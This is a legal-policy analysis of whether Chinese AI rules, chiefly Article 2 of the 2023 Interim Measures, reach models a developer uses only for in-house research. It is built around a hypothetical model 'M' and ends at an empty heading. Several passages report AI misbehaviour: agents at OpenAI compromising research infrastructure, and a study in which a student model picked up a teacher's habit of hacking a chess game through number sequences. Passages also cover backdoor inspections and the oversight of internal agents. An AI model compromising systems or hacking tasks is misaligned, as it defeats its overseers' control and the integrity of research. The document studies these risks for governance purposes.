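# Do Chinese, South Korean and Japanese AI rules cover models used only for in-house research?

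## What would it take for an AI rule to reach a model that never leaves the company?

China, South Korea and Japan have each adopted national AI rules since 2023. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (the Interim Measures) took effect on 15 August 2023. South Korea's AI Basic Act, a framework law, took effect on 22 January 2026, and Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in 2025. Non-binding documents, such as China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, supplement these laws. Many AI rules, in these countries and elsewhere, start to apply when a company offers a system to someone outside the company.

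An internal research model is a model that its developer uses in-house for research and has not offered to anyone outside. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2026) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release, and that other models may stay internal for their whole lifetime. Researchers often use the wider term "internal deployment", which also covers, for example, a model used only by the company's legal department.

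### A working day of automated AI research

Automated AI research means using AI systems to do the work of building AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into four stages: finding and ranking research ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing code and assembling datasets), running the experiments, and analysing the results. At the low end of automation, a model suggests hypotheses to a human researcher, and at the high end, teams of AI systems would carry out every stage.

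MiniMax, a Chinese developer, has described how its team normally does reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for its M2 series of models. A researcher first discusses an idea with an agent, a model that can use tools and work through many steps on its own. The agent helps review the literature, tracks the experiment's specification, prepares the data and launches the run. It then monitors the run, reads the logs, debugs, corrects the code and runs quick tests. The researchers join for critical decisions and discussions. MiniMax estimates that its M2.7 model can handle 30% to 50% of this workflow. The company later put M2.7 on sale, but the version its researchers used before then was an internal research model.

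American developers have published figures on the scale of such work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging by May 2026. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally take two to three days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents in its research organisation were completing 3.1 workdays for every human workday as of mid-August 2026. These are the companies' own measurements, and Anthropic warns that counting lines of code overstates the gain in productivity. The totals also understate human involvement. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and very little of the agents' output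 was high-level planning.

### Why in-house use could matter before release

A model in the laboratory may have fewer restrictions than the same model on the market. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) point out that companies often run "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request, and that an internal research system may be able to access private code and launch training runs. Problems have already occurred at this stage. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

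Mistakes can also pass from one model to the next. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that once flaws in AI-written research work have carried over into a trained model, the developer may never detect them, and removing them is expensive because it requires retraining the model. Misbehaviour might spread through training data that looks harmless. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, steered a "teacher" model so that it cheated at a chess game it could win only by hacking. They then trained a "student" model only on sequences of numbers that the teacher had produced. The student tried to hack the game in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the same model without this training.

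That result may not hold for every new model. The teacher and student came from the same base model, and the size of the effect depended on the set-up. The students also learned through LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the whole phenomenon to that method. A successor that a developer trains from scratch might not pick up hidden traits in this way, but it could still inherit ordinary errors in the code or the data.

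Anyone who steals a model's parameters can run the model, even if its owner never sold access to it. A stolen helpful-only version would lack the refusals and filters that companies add for customers.

A regulator can learn about a released model from user reports, outside research and press coverage, but has none of these sources for an internal research model. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, illustrates how little may become public even when a company gives evaluators access. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported METR's headline finding that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found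 most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers to move faster.

There are also reasons not to regulate in-house research. The users are employees whom the company knows and can discipline. Chan and colleagues observe that agents produce extensive logs of their work, that a company can monitor them continuously, which it could not do with people, and that automation may speed up safety research as well as other research. A broad rule would also apply to university groups that pose none of these risks. The need for a rule depends largely on whether developers monitor their own models well enough voluntarily, and outsiders have little data on that.

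### Model M and its two owners

Take a developer that trains a model, M, with 1.2 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. This number is M's training compute, the total number of operations that went into training it. It is a quantity and not a speed. A common rule of thumb counts six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, so a model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text would come to

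6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26.

For six months the developer uses M to write code, run experiments and generate training data for M's successor. It doesn't offer M to anyone outside the company, whether through an app, paid access, a download or a trial for a business partner.

The developer comes in two versions. The *firm* already sells other AI products, such as a chatbot that runs on an older, smaller model. The *laboratory* only does research and has never supplied an AI system to anyone. M and its work are the same in both.

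### Four kinds of trigger

A trigger is the fact that makes a rule apply. Suppose four countries all require a risk assessment and a report to a ministry, and their laws differ only in the trigger.

| Trigger | Who must assess and report | M at the firm | M at the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act of offering | Anyone who offers an AI service to the public | Not covered | Not covered |
| The status of the person | Any business that provides AI | Covered, if the duty extends to all its models | Not covered |
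| A property of the system | Anyone who trains a model with at least 10^26 operations | Covered | Covered |
| The activity | Anyone who uses AI to develop AI | Covered | Covered |

The law in the first row applies only when someone offers a service to the public. Such a law is fairly easy to enforce, because the ministry can see the service, but it covers none of M's six months of work. If the developer launched M in the seventh month, the duty would begin only then, when the successor might already have finished training on M's data.

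A trigger based on status gives a stranger result. The firm and the laboratory run the same model for the same purpose, but only the firm comes under the law, because it sells an unrelated chatbot. Even that is uncertain, since the firm's lawyers would argue that the duty concerns the products it provides and that this model is not one of them. The outcome depends on the wording of the definition, above all the verb "provide".

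Training compute is a useful test because it does not depend on who owns the model or how they use it. South Korea's AI Basic Act uses a threshold of 10^26 operations as part of the test for its safety duty. But compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. A developer could stop at 0.9 × 10^26 operations, use the smaller model for the same research and avoid the duty. The ministry also cannot easily find out that an in-house model exists. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator needs facts such as training compute and use to show that a rule applies, but often cannot demand those facts until it has shown that the rule applies.

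A rule on using AI to develop AI would also cover the smaller model, but not M if the developer used it only to answer payroll questions. Such a rule would most directly address the concerns about automated AI research. It would also be the hardest to draft, because it would need a threshold of scale or autonomy to exclude a student who asks a chatbot to fix a training script. In-house use seldom provides a clear threshold. As Kwon and Casper note, a model may pass from experiment to daily reliance without any single moment that counts as deployment.

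Legislators can also combine triggers, in which case M must meet them all. If a law applied only to businesses that provide AI, and only for models above 10^26 operations, the laboratory would escape despite M's size. If the law covered only the large models that a business provides to others, the firm would escape too.

### Carve-outs, silence and soft law

A model used only for in-house research can fall outside a law for two reasons. The law may be silent, meaning that nothing in it excludes in-house research but the model does not meet the conditions that trigger the law. Or the law may contain a research carve-out, a clause that expressly exempts research and development or in-house use. China's Interim Measures have a carve-out for organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it as a service to the public in mainland China.

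A law that doesn't mention in-house models is easier to extend to them than one that exempts them. A ministry might read "public" or "provide" more broadly than developers expect, or fill the gap with a decree if the law allows it. To remove an exemption, the government would normally have to amend the law. But an exemption has its own conditions and applies only within the law that contains it. Suppose the compute law in the table exempted "models used solely for research". M would then be exempt in both variants, even though it is above the compute threshold. If the firm let its support staff use M to draft replies to customers, M would no longer be used "solely" for research and the duty would return. M might not qualify even before that, because it is arguable whether work on the next commercial model counts as "research".

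Western law is similarly mixed. Kwon and Casper read the EU AI Act as able to reach a system that a company puts into service for its own use, with a narrow exemption for systems built and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo still treats the coverage of in-house use as an open question. California's SB 53 and, from January 2027, New York's RAISE Act require large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and to send regulators confidential quarterly summaries. Neither law defines the "extensive" internal use that calls for a review. The proposed US federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let the government request code, data and model weights from developers, but its ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only once a system left the developer's custody.

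A text can also cover M and still have little force. Binding law creates obligations that an authority or a court can enforce, for example with a fine or an order to stop, although some statutes contain duties with no penalty attached. Soft law, such as China's Framework 2.0 and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, consists of official guidelines, frameworks and standards that state expectations but carry no penalty of their own. Its drafters can give it a wide scope because coming under it by accident does not lead to a fine. A guideline may therefore cover model development from the start, even where a statute applies only once there is a product.

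Soft law can still gain force indirectly. A government department may write a guideline into its purchasing contracts, a court may use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care, and a legislature may later turn it into a statute. The firm has customers and perhaps public contracts, so it has some reason to follow such a guideline while it works with M. The laboratory has neither, so it would be under much less pressure to follow one.

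## What do China's generative AI measures cover, and what do they leave out?

China's Interim Measures apply only when someone offers a service to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, drafted them and issued them in July 2023 with six other bodies, including the science, industry and public security ministries. Whether they cover M during its six months of in-house research depends almost entirely on Article 2, which sets their scope. English translations of that article differ slightly.

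### The three paragraphs of Article 2

The first paragraph of Article 2 of the CAC's Interim Measures (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023, Chinese text) covers the use of generative AI technology to provide the public in mainland China with services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content. M is generative AI technology because Article 22 includes any model that can generate such content. The code that M writes probably counts too. An April 2023 draft listed code by name, and although the final text does not, "other content" is wide enough to include it. M nevertheless falls outside Article 2's first paragraph because its developer provides no service to the public. The Interim Measures do not define "public", so a trial with a few business partners could be hard to classify, but a company's own researchers working on its own model are not the public in any ordinary sense.

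The limit to mainland China applies to where the users are. The Chinese word is 境内, literally "inside the borders". Its opposite, 境外, includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan as well as foreign countries, according to a translators' note in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard on generative AI from the State Administration for Market Regulation. The rules therefore cover a foreign company that serves users in Beijing, and under Article 20 the CAC must arrange technical measures against foreign services that break them. If a Shanghai developer sold access to M only in Singapore, the first paragraph would not cover it, even though M would no longer be an internal research model.

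The second paragraph gives priority to other state rules on news, film and the arts, and does not affect M. The third is the research carve-out. The Interim Measures do not apply where the bodies it lists research, develop or apply generative AI technology but have not provided generative AI services to the mainland public. The list covers industry associations, companies, educational and research institutions, public cultural bodies and professional bodies, and ends with 等, "and so on".

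Strictly speaking, the third paragraph adds little to the first, which already left out models that aren't used to provide a public service. But because the third paragraph explicitly mentions companies, development and application, an official would find it hard to interpret "service" as including a developer's internal tools.

### "Use", "apply" and "have not provided"

Two English translations of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) word an exclusion differently. China Law Translate's version, which AGORA reproduces, excludes bodies that "research, develop, and use" the technology. The LexisNexis translation of the Cyberspace Administration of China's text has "research, develop, or apply".

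The Chinese verbs in the exclusion are 研发, to research and develop, and 应用, to apply. The Interim Measures have two other words for "use": 利用 for a provider who uses the technology to offer a service, and 使用 for a customer who uses that service. China Law Translate translates 应用, 利用 and 使用 all as "use", while LexisNexis distinguishes them. "Apply" is the closer translation of 应用, and China Law Translate itself uses "application" for it in Article 5. The exclusion is about bodies that apply the technology and offer nothing to the public, so it would be strained to read "apply" as meaning only building products, which would deny the exclusion to a company that simply runs a model for its own work. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun took the exclusion to cover in-house use from the start. *平衡与发展* ("Balance and Development") (Duan, Cai and Jin, 2023) heads its discussion with the statement that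 the scope excludes development and internal application, both of which are involved in M's six months.

The difference between "and" and "or" matters less. The Chinese text has only a list comma, which can mean either. If it meant "and", so that a body had to do everything on the list, a company that only applied a model it had bought would lose the carve-out, but it would still fall outside the first paragraph because it provides nothing to the public. M's developer does everything on the list, so the choice of reading doesn't affect it.

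The two translations also differ in tense. China Law Translate uses "have not provided", while LexisNexis uses "do not provide". The first is better because the Chinese 未 usually means "have not" or "not yet". The exemption therefore lasts only until a public service begins, and a research institute that launches a public chatbot can't rely on its status to stay exempt.

### Does the firm's chatbot change anything?

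In the Chinese sentence, the subject of "have not provided" is the organisation, so the laboratory clearly qualifies for the carve-out. But if mainland users can reach the firm's chatbot, the firm has provided generative AI services to the public. Read literally, the carve-out no longer applies to it.

Commentators' summaries of the sentence would give different answers. Kawashima Fujio, a legal scholar at Kobe University, describes the exempt group in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (2025) as persons who develop or apply the technology and do not provide services to the mainland public. The firm would fall outside that group. Duan and colleagues describe the exemption as covering the development and application of technology that nobody offers to the public, which would include M whoever owned it.

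Even without the carve-out, the firm could argue that M falls outside the first paragraph, because the firm provides the chatbot, not M, to the public. But several later articles place duties on "providers", which Article 22 defines as organisations or individuals that provide generative AI services, and the chatbot makes the firm a provider. Article 7 requires providers to carry out pre-training and fine-tuning lawfully but does not specify for which model, so an official could argue that it covers M's training too.

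The argument is probably wrong. Article 7 belongs to a set of rules that cover services to the public, and an official question-and-answer document, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, describes generative AI services as the object of regulation. On this view, the firm and the laboratory are in the same position while M stays in-house. But the wording leaves room for doubt only about the firm.

### How development left the scope

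The CAC published the draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. Kawashima characterises it as a strongly controlling text that covered the stages from development to the provision of services. Its Article 2 applied to those who researched, developed or used generative AI products to provide services to the mainland public. Because of this reference to the public, it is unclear whether the draft would have covered a laboratory with no plans to launch anything. A company developing a model for a public product would have had more reason to expect coverage, because the article named development. The final text removed the term for research and development from the provision on what the measures cover and used it in the exemption instead.

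Other changes also lightened the load on developers. The table draws on Han Kun's comparison of the two texts, Han Kun's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023).

| | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity that triggers the rules | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the mainland public | Using generative AI technology to serve the mainland public |
| Development and in-house use with no public service | Not mentioned | Expressly excluded |
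| Security assessment | Before any service to the public | For services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Quality of training data | Provider must be able to guarantee it | Provider must take effective measures to improve it |
| Fine set by the measures themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

Authorities can still penalise providers under other laws. Where those laws don't cover a violation, the authorities can warn or publicly criticise the provider, order it to correct the problem and, in serious cases, suspend the service. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) interprets the change as a preference for correction before punishment. Suspension, the heaviest of these sanctions, would not affect an internal research model because it provides no service.

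Officials gave only a short explanation for the narrower scope. The question-and-answer document lists the focus on services among the choices meant to promote the healthy development of generative AI. Reuters' *China publishes interim rules on generative AI* also linked limiting the rules to public services with the regulators' wish to support the technology. Duan and colleagues write that the drafters accepted public comments, and that the change greatly reduced the compliance burden at the research stage and reassured companies that wanted to use generative AI internally to work more efficiently.

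The CAC, which wrote the draft, is closely tied to the Communist Party's propaganda department and manages online opinion. In Kawashima's view, the draft reflected those concerns more than industrial policy. The final version, which the CAC issued jointly with economic and science agencies, cited the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress as an additional legal basis. Kawashima calls the change an abrupt turn towards innovation.

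These accounts are consistent with each other, and the CAC's role may explain why it accepted rules that apply only when a model is used to serve the public. The official document lists problems with false information, violations of personal information rights, data security and bias. A regulator concerned mainly with what people read online loses little by waiting until the public can use a model. In their explanations, neither the officials nor the lawyers consider that a model might do harm inside a laboratory or pass its faults to a successor model, so the carve-out is weak evidence that the drafters considered automated AI research and judged it safe.

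The CAC still runs its filing system under the 2023 text, as its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) confirms. Measures on AI companions and other human-like services, in force since 15 July 2026, also apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026). In July 2026 the CAC also reopened consultation on a revision of its older, general rules for internet information services. The draft has a new section on AI and mentions the response to larger AI safety risks, but Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026) says that section is for internet information services that use AI. On that description, it would not cover M in the laboratory either.

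### What a public launch sets in motion

If the developer opens M to the mainland public in the seventh month and the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" (China Law Translate's wording), Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing. The phrase goes back to a 2018 CAC regulation on services such as blogs and chat. Kawashima says that regulation was meant to deal with the spread of harmful information and with mobilisation that the authorities could not control. A general chatbot open to everyone easily fits the description. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (Xie and Zhao, 2023) calls the assessment and the filing the core regulatory requirements for generative AI products.

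In practice, the CAC has a filing procedure specifically for generative AI services, and developers file through its local offices. A service that calls a model that has already completed filing, for example through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model), goes through a simpler local registration. Providers must then show users the model's name and its filing or registration number.

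By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications or functions had completed registration, according to the CAC. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. The average filing time has also fallen to two months, at least in Beijing, according to a city government press conference covered in GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). These totals don't measure how many models exist in Chinese laboratories, and M would not appear in either of them until its developer prepared a launch.

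Enforcement also tends to begin with products the public can see. Xie and Zhao recall that a leading app store operator removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps on 31 July 2023 because they lacked the licences needed to operate in China. There is no comparable intermediary between a developer and its own research staff.

The technical benchmark for the filing is the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so it is formally soft law, but it states that it supports filing and registration. That gives anyone who wants to launch a service a strong reason to follow it. Its drafting group included Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax. Like the Interim Measures, it defines a generative AI service as one provided to the public.

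Much of the standard concerns content. It names 31 safety risks, including incitement to subvert state power, discrimination, breaches of trade secrets and unreliable answers. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all of them, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of these risks. The developer also needs two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The second includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a developer cannot pass by making the model decline every sensitive topic.

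### Which parts of the research phase come up later?

Some duties apply to work the developer did before launch. Under Article 7, a provider must use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. It must also take effective measures to make the training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. Article 8 requires clear rules and quality checks for data annotation, the labelling of examples for training.

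While M is in-house, the laboratory is not a provider and has none of these duties under the Interim Measures. At launch it becomes one, and the standard turns the general duties into checks on what happened months earlier:

- If more than 5% of the material from a data source is illegal or "unhealthy", the developer may not use that source for training.
- Assessors manually sample at least 4,000 items for each type of training data, such as text or images, and at least 96% of them must pass.
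- For data that the developer gathered itself, they sample at least 1,000 items and look for collection records, such as timestamps and information about the source.

A developer can't easily reconstruct such records afterwards. One that expects to launch M therefore has good reason to keep them from the first day of training, although the Interim Measures do not yet apply to it. Article 19 adds a power of inspection. Providers must explain the sources, scale and types of their training data, their annotation rules and how their algorithms work, and give the authorities the technical and data support they need. (China Law Translate has "models" in place of "scale" here, but the Chinese word, 规模, refers to size. A provider does not have to list the models it used in its research.)

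If the developer launches M's successor and keeps M in-house, the examination covers less of how M itself worked, but M's research can still come up in three ways. The standard counts "self-produced data" among the data that a developer gathers itself, so text that M generated to train the successor should need records and have to pass the content checks. The standard also defines annotation as manual or automatic, so M's labelling of examples would count. (China Law Translate has "manual tagging" in Article 8, but the final text dropped the April draft's limit to manual work.) Finally, the standard requires regular security audits of development frameworks and code, which would include training code that M had written.

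In each case an assessor would check M's output, looking for banned content in its data and security holes in its code. Dubiński and colleagues used sequences of numbers to pass on a tendency to cheat. The content filters would have found nothing wrong with those sequences, and cheating on a task is not one of the 31 risks. The standard also requires developers to inspect models regularly for backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. These inspections might reveal a planted fault, but they are less suited to finding a general habit that the successor has picked up from M.

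The standard's requirements on training data, model safety and safety measures do not address how much of the research M carried out by itself, which internal systems it could access, whether it tried to get around restrictions, or who supervised it. The closest provision requires providers to separate, physically or logically, the environments in which they train and run a model, to prevent data leaks and improper access. A model that launches training runs works in both environments. An assessor might ask about this when a successor to M is filed, but the provision concerns the security of the service and would cover M's research only if read generously.

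An inspector could try to learn more about M under Article 19, since the provider must explain the sources of its training data and M is one of the successor's sources. That inquiry would still be about the successor, which the developer now offers to the public. If the developer launches neither model, it has nothing to file, and the Interim Measures give the CAC no power to ask what M did.

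## When does in-house use in China become a service to the public?

The Interim Measures cover services to "the public" in mainland China but do not define the term. When the CAC published them, it answered a question about their scope in an accompanying question-and-answer document by repeating Article 2. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* (undated), a filing guide on the website of Guangzhou's industry and information technology bureau, also refers to services for the mainland public without defining it. Luo, Dan and Ponder (2023), in *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures*, expected officials to decide case by case until further guidance came out.

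Chinese lawyers often treat a service as public if it is open to "unspecified" (不特定) people, meaning people the provider has not selected in advance. The word "unspecified" is not in Article 2. Most of the guidance below is legal opinion of this kind and does not bind the CAC.

Enforcement has so far dealt with easier cases. *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南* (2026), an unofficial filing guide supported by the Beijing Culture and Entertainment Law Society and two other bodies, lists examples from 2025, all involving websites or apps with outside users. Officials in Jiangsu found 50 websites and 42 apps that offered generative AI without the required filing or registration, and told them to complete it by a deadline. Shanghai's regulator made three websites take down their AI functions, then opened penalty cases against them for restoring the functions without a security assessment. This was the first time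 it had used the Interim Measures to punish anyone.

### Employees and sister companies

Employees using M for their own work are the clearest case of use that is not a service to the public. To cover them, an official would have to argue that staff are also members of the public, and that a model open to tens of thousands of them is a public service. Luo and colleagues warned that a broad reading of "public" could make the limits of the carve-out unclear, but the carve-out expressly mentions companies that apply the technology.

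Duan and colleagues read it that way in 2023, and later commentary is consistent with that reading. *企业使用者视角下* (Li Jun, 2025) contrasts closed in-house use with services for an unspecified public, which usually need an algorithm filing and a security assessment. It should make no difference if the researchers publish a paper that M helped to write, because readers see M's output but cannot make M generate anything.

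Now suppose the laboratory's parent company also owns a games studio whose programmers use M. The better argument is that the laboratory is not serving the public, even if the programmers count as outsiders, because they are a closed group whom both companies can identify. An official could still say that this is no longer internal application, because the studio is a separate legal person.

Neither the Interim Measures nor the CAC's answers mention corporate groups, so this conclusion rests on the wording alone. According to the Beijing guide, Siming district in Xiamen rewards a developer for completing a filing only if it has served at least five unaffiliated businesses in the year. The district evidently doesn't regard sister companies as ordinary customers, but this is a subsidy rule, so it is only weak evidence of what counts as a service to the public.

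The use becomes a service to the public if the studio lets M speak for a character in an online game, because the players are members of the public. The laboratory may then be a provider along with the studio.

### Access sold only to other businesses

Selling access through an API instead of a chat window doesn't by itself exempt a developer from the Interim Measures. The CAC's answers define a provider to include anyone who provides generative AI services through an API, and the national standard used for filing has a similar definition. In both documents, however, a "generative AI service" means a service to the public, so the definition of a provider still depends on the undefined word "public".

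Suppose M's developer sells access to three companies. A bank lets its own programmers use M, a retailer uses M to answer questions on its shopping site, and a software company builds M into an accounting program that any small business can buy.

For sales to business customers, Li recommends looking at the audience, how the developer delivers the service and how far the output may spread. The bank's use is closed on all three counts. In the commentary *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, Jia and Wang (2023) also expected the carve-out to create business opportunities for services not offered to the public.

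The retailer's use is more likely than internal use to count as a service to the public. Xie and Zhao consider it fairly likely that the Interim Measures apply when a developer sells a company a product that reaches unspecified people, such as one for customer service. Luo and colleagues go further, saying that in theory the Measures could cover both the developer that supplies the technology and the company that offers it to consumers, provided the mainland public uses it.

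The accounting program is a harder case, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about it. Its users are businesses and the program's output will probably stay in their accounts, but the software company doesn't choose those users. Even if the program is a public service, it needs a filing only if it can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Xie and Zhao advise reading that condition broadly too, because a fairly open audience of unspecified users may be enough to meet it.

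The official definition establishes only that an interface can count as a service to the public. The distinction between the bank and the retailer comes from law-firm opinion, although the registration system supports it in practice. The retailer can't use the simpler local registration unless M is filed. The Beijing guide recommends that companies choose filed base models and ask suppliers for proof of compliance. A developer that wants customers like the retailer therefore has a commercial reason to file M, even if it believes it serves only businesses.

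### A test by invitation

Before a launch, the developer might open M only to ten university researchers it knows. The Beijing guide's timetable includes internal testing in the two months before a company submits its filing, which implies that some models are tested before they are filed. But the Chinese term, 内测, can mean a test by staff or a closed test with outsiders, and the timetable does not specify which.

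The same guide lists as a common mistake the belief that internal tests and public betas are not services to the public. It says that the current rules have no exemption for testing, and that they cover a test if its users are unspecified members of the public. Xie and Zhao also think a test may already be a public service once its number of users reaches "a certain scale", but they give no figure.

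These criteria can give opposite answers. If 5,000 named employees of partner companies test M, the test is large but its users are specified. If the developer posts 50 access codes on a forum for whoever takes them first, the test is small but open to strangers. The second test looks more like a service to the public, because access codes do little to limit the audience if the developer doesn't decide who receives them. Still, a cautious developer would not assume that the first test is not a service to the public just because its users are specified.

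Another regulator, the industry ministry, proposed stricter rules in 2017. According to Xie and Zhao, the draft would have required a security assessment before a new internet service went live to the public, and it expressly included pilots and commercial trials. It had apparently not taken effect when they wrote in 2023. The Interim Measures have no such wording, and the view that some tests count as a service to the public comes from a law firm and an unofficial guide.

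### Open weights without a hosted service

Suppose the developer publishes M's parameters (open weights) for anyone to download and run, but hosts nothing itself. The audience is clearly the public, so the dispute is about whether the developer provides a service.

The argument for coverage starts with the CAC's definition of a provider, which includes supply through programmable interfaces "and other means". A download could be another means. If it is not, the rules have a practical gap. When a person runs M on a home computer, no company stands between the developer and the user, so nobody but the developer could be the provider.

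However, the Interim Measures distinguish generative AI technology, which includes models, from generative AI services. A file of parameters generates content only when someone runs it. The standard's examples of supply are interactive and programmable interfaces, both of which give users content from a model that is already running. On this reading, the developer has published technology, and a company that later hosts M for the public is the provider. The Beijing guide is consistent with this reading, since it treats building a service on an unfiled foreign open-source model as the mistake of the company that offers the service.

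The text favours the developer here, but the CAC's answers of 2023 do not mention open weights. Luo and colleagues take a broad view of who is a provider, but they were writing about developers that make *services* available to others, so their view does not settle the point. If the developer also put up a public demonstration page, there would be little doubt that it was providing a service to the public, because it would be running M for anyone who visited.

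### A service only for users abroad

If the firm sells access to M only in Singapore, Article 2 should not apply. China Briefing's *How to Interpret China's First Effort to Regulate Generative AI Measures* (2023), from a consultancy for foreign investors, describes technologies aimed at users outside China as exempt.

The CAC used the same phrase, services "to the public" within China's borders, in its December 2025 draft on human-like AI services. In *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, Jia Weiheng and Long Jiwei (2026) of the law firm Han Kun interpret the phrase as covering services supplied to users in China, whether from within the country or from abroad. Under this interpretation, a developer with customers in Shanghai could not avoid the rules by moving M's servers to Singapore.

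Mainland users may get access to M anyway. Whether Article 2 applies depends on whom the developer serves, not on a label such as "international version". A developer that blocks mainland connections and rejects mainland phone numbers could plausibly argue that it does not provide M to the few people who get around the barriers. That argument would be much weaker if the developer knowingly took their money.

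A company with no presence in China faces limited consequences. Luo and colleagues note that Article 20 gives regulators no power to audit a foreign provider, although they can have its service blocked. Regulators can more easily act against a developer based in Shanghai. The opinions on this case come from lawyers and consultants, and the CAC's answers do not go beyond the text.

### An older model on sale and a stronger one in the laboratory

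In these cases the question was who uses M. The firm's own position is uncertain because it also runs a public chatbot. The chatbot runs on an older model, while the firm uses M, which is stronger and unreleased, to train and test M's successors. It is unclear whether the firm loses the carve-out for everything it does or only for the chatbot.

The firm-by-firm reading is the literal one, since the subject of the Chinese sentence is the organisation. The sentence does not limit public services to ones built with the same technology, so on this reading the chatbot would end the exemption for M too. A commentary by the law firm Han Kun (2026) could support this, because it describes the exempt group as those engaged *only* in development and internal application. But the word "only" does not appear in Article 2, and the commentary summarises the rule in one sentence without discussing a firm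 with two models.

The model-by-model reading interprets the carve-out together with the first paragraph of Article 2. Xie and Zhao say that Article 2 defines a single scope by stating both what falls inside it and what falls outside. If so, the carve-out covers whatever the first paragraph leaves out, including a model that nobody offers to the public.

The firm-by-firm reading also has odd results. A university that opened a small public chatbot would lose the exemption for every model in its laboratories. The first paragraph would still not cover those models, and many of the duties would make little sense for them. M, for example, has no outside users who need a service agreement or a complaints channel.

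Administrative practice supports the model-by-model reading. The register totals that MLex reported count services and applications, not companies. Guangzhou's guide says that each filing number goes to a model. As the Beijing guide describes it, the application form covers the model that the company wants to launch, including its functions, its training data and whether it builds on a filed model. The guide mentions no questions about other models that the company runs. A company that fine-tunes someone else's filed model has to file the result as a new service. Local governments also count by model. Longhua district in Shenzhen, for example, pays 500,000 yuan for each model that completes filing, up to 2 million yuan a year for one organisation.

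This evidence is indirect, because officials reviewing a model for launch have little reason to ask about models that stay in-house. But it does show that they don't treat one filing as covering the whole company, or one public product as a reason to examine all the company's models. The firm-by-firm reading is also weak for separate reasons, so the model-by-model reading is more likely.

The firm would still have to keep M separate from the chatbot. The likely results below are based on the wording of Article 2, not on any official ruling.

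| What M does | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Trains and tests unreleased successors | M stays outside the Interim Measures |
| Produces training data for an update of the chatbot | M stays outside, but the firm may have to amend the chatbot's filing |
| Rewrites the chatbot's answers before users see them | M is probably part of the public service |
| Answers a small share of the chatbot's users as a trial | The firm is providing M to the public |

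The Beijing guide counts failing to amend a filing after a major change as a form of "false filing", but it does not specify how much retraining is major. Whether using M to rewrite answers is a service to the public is also arguable. Users never interact with M directly, but the firm uses M to generate the text they receive, which is close to the wording of Article 2. If M only marked each answer as acceptable or not, the firm could argue that M generates no content for the public.

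## Do other Chinese rules reach AI research before release?

The carve-out in Article 2 exempts in-house research only from the Interim Measures. Other Chinese rules apply whether or not a developer offers a service. Science and technology ethics review comes closest to covering M's work, because it applies to research itself.

| Rules | Trigger | Main duty | Penalty | M while in-house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
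| Ethics review measures (2023 and 2026) | Research or development that may pose ethical risks | Approval by an ethics committee | Under other laws | Probably covered |
| Cybersecurity Law | Running a network | Security measures, logs, incident reports | Fines, up to 2 million yuan for most operators | Covers the developer's network |
| Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law | Handling data | Lawful and secure handling | Fines, which can be large for personal information | Covers M's training data |
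| Deep synthesis rules | Providing or supporting an internet information service | Algorithm filing in some cases | Under other laws | Not covered |

### Approval before the research starts

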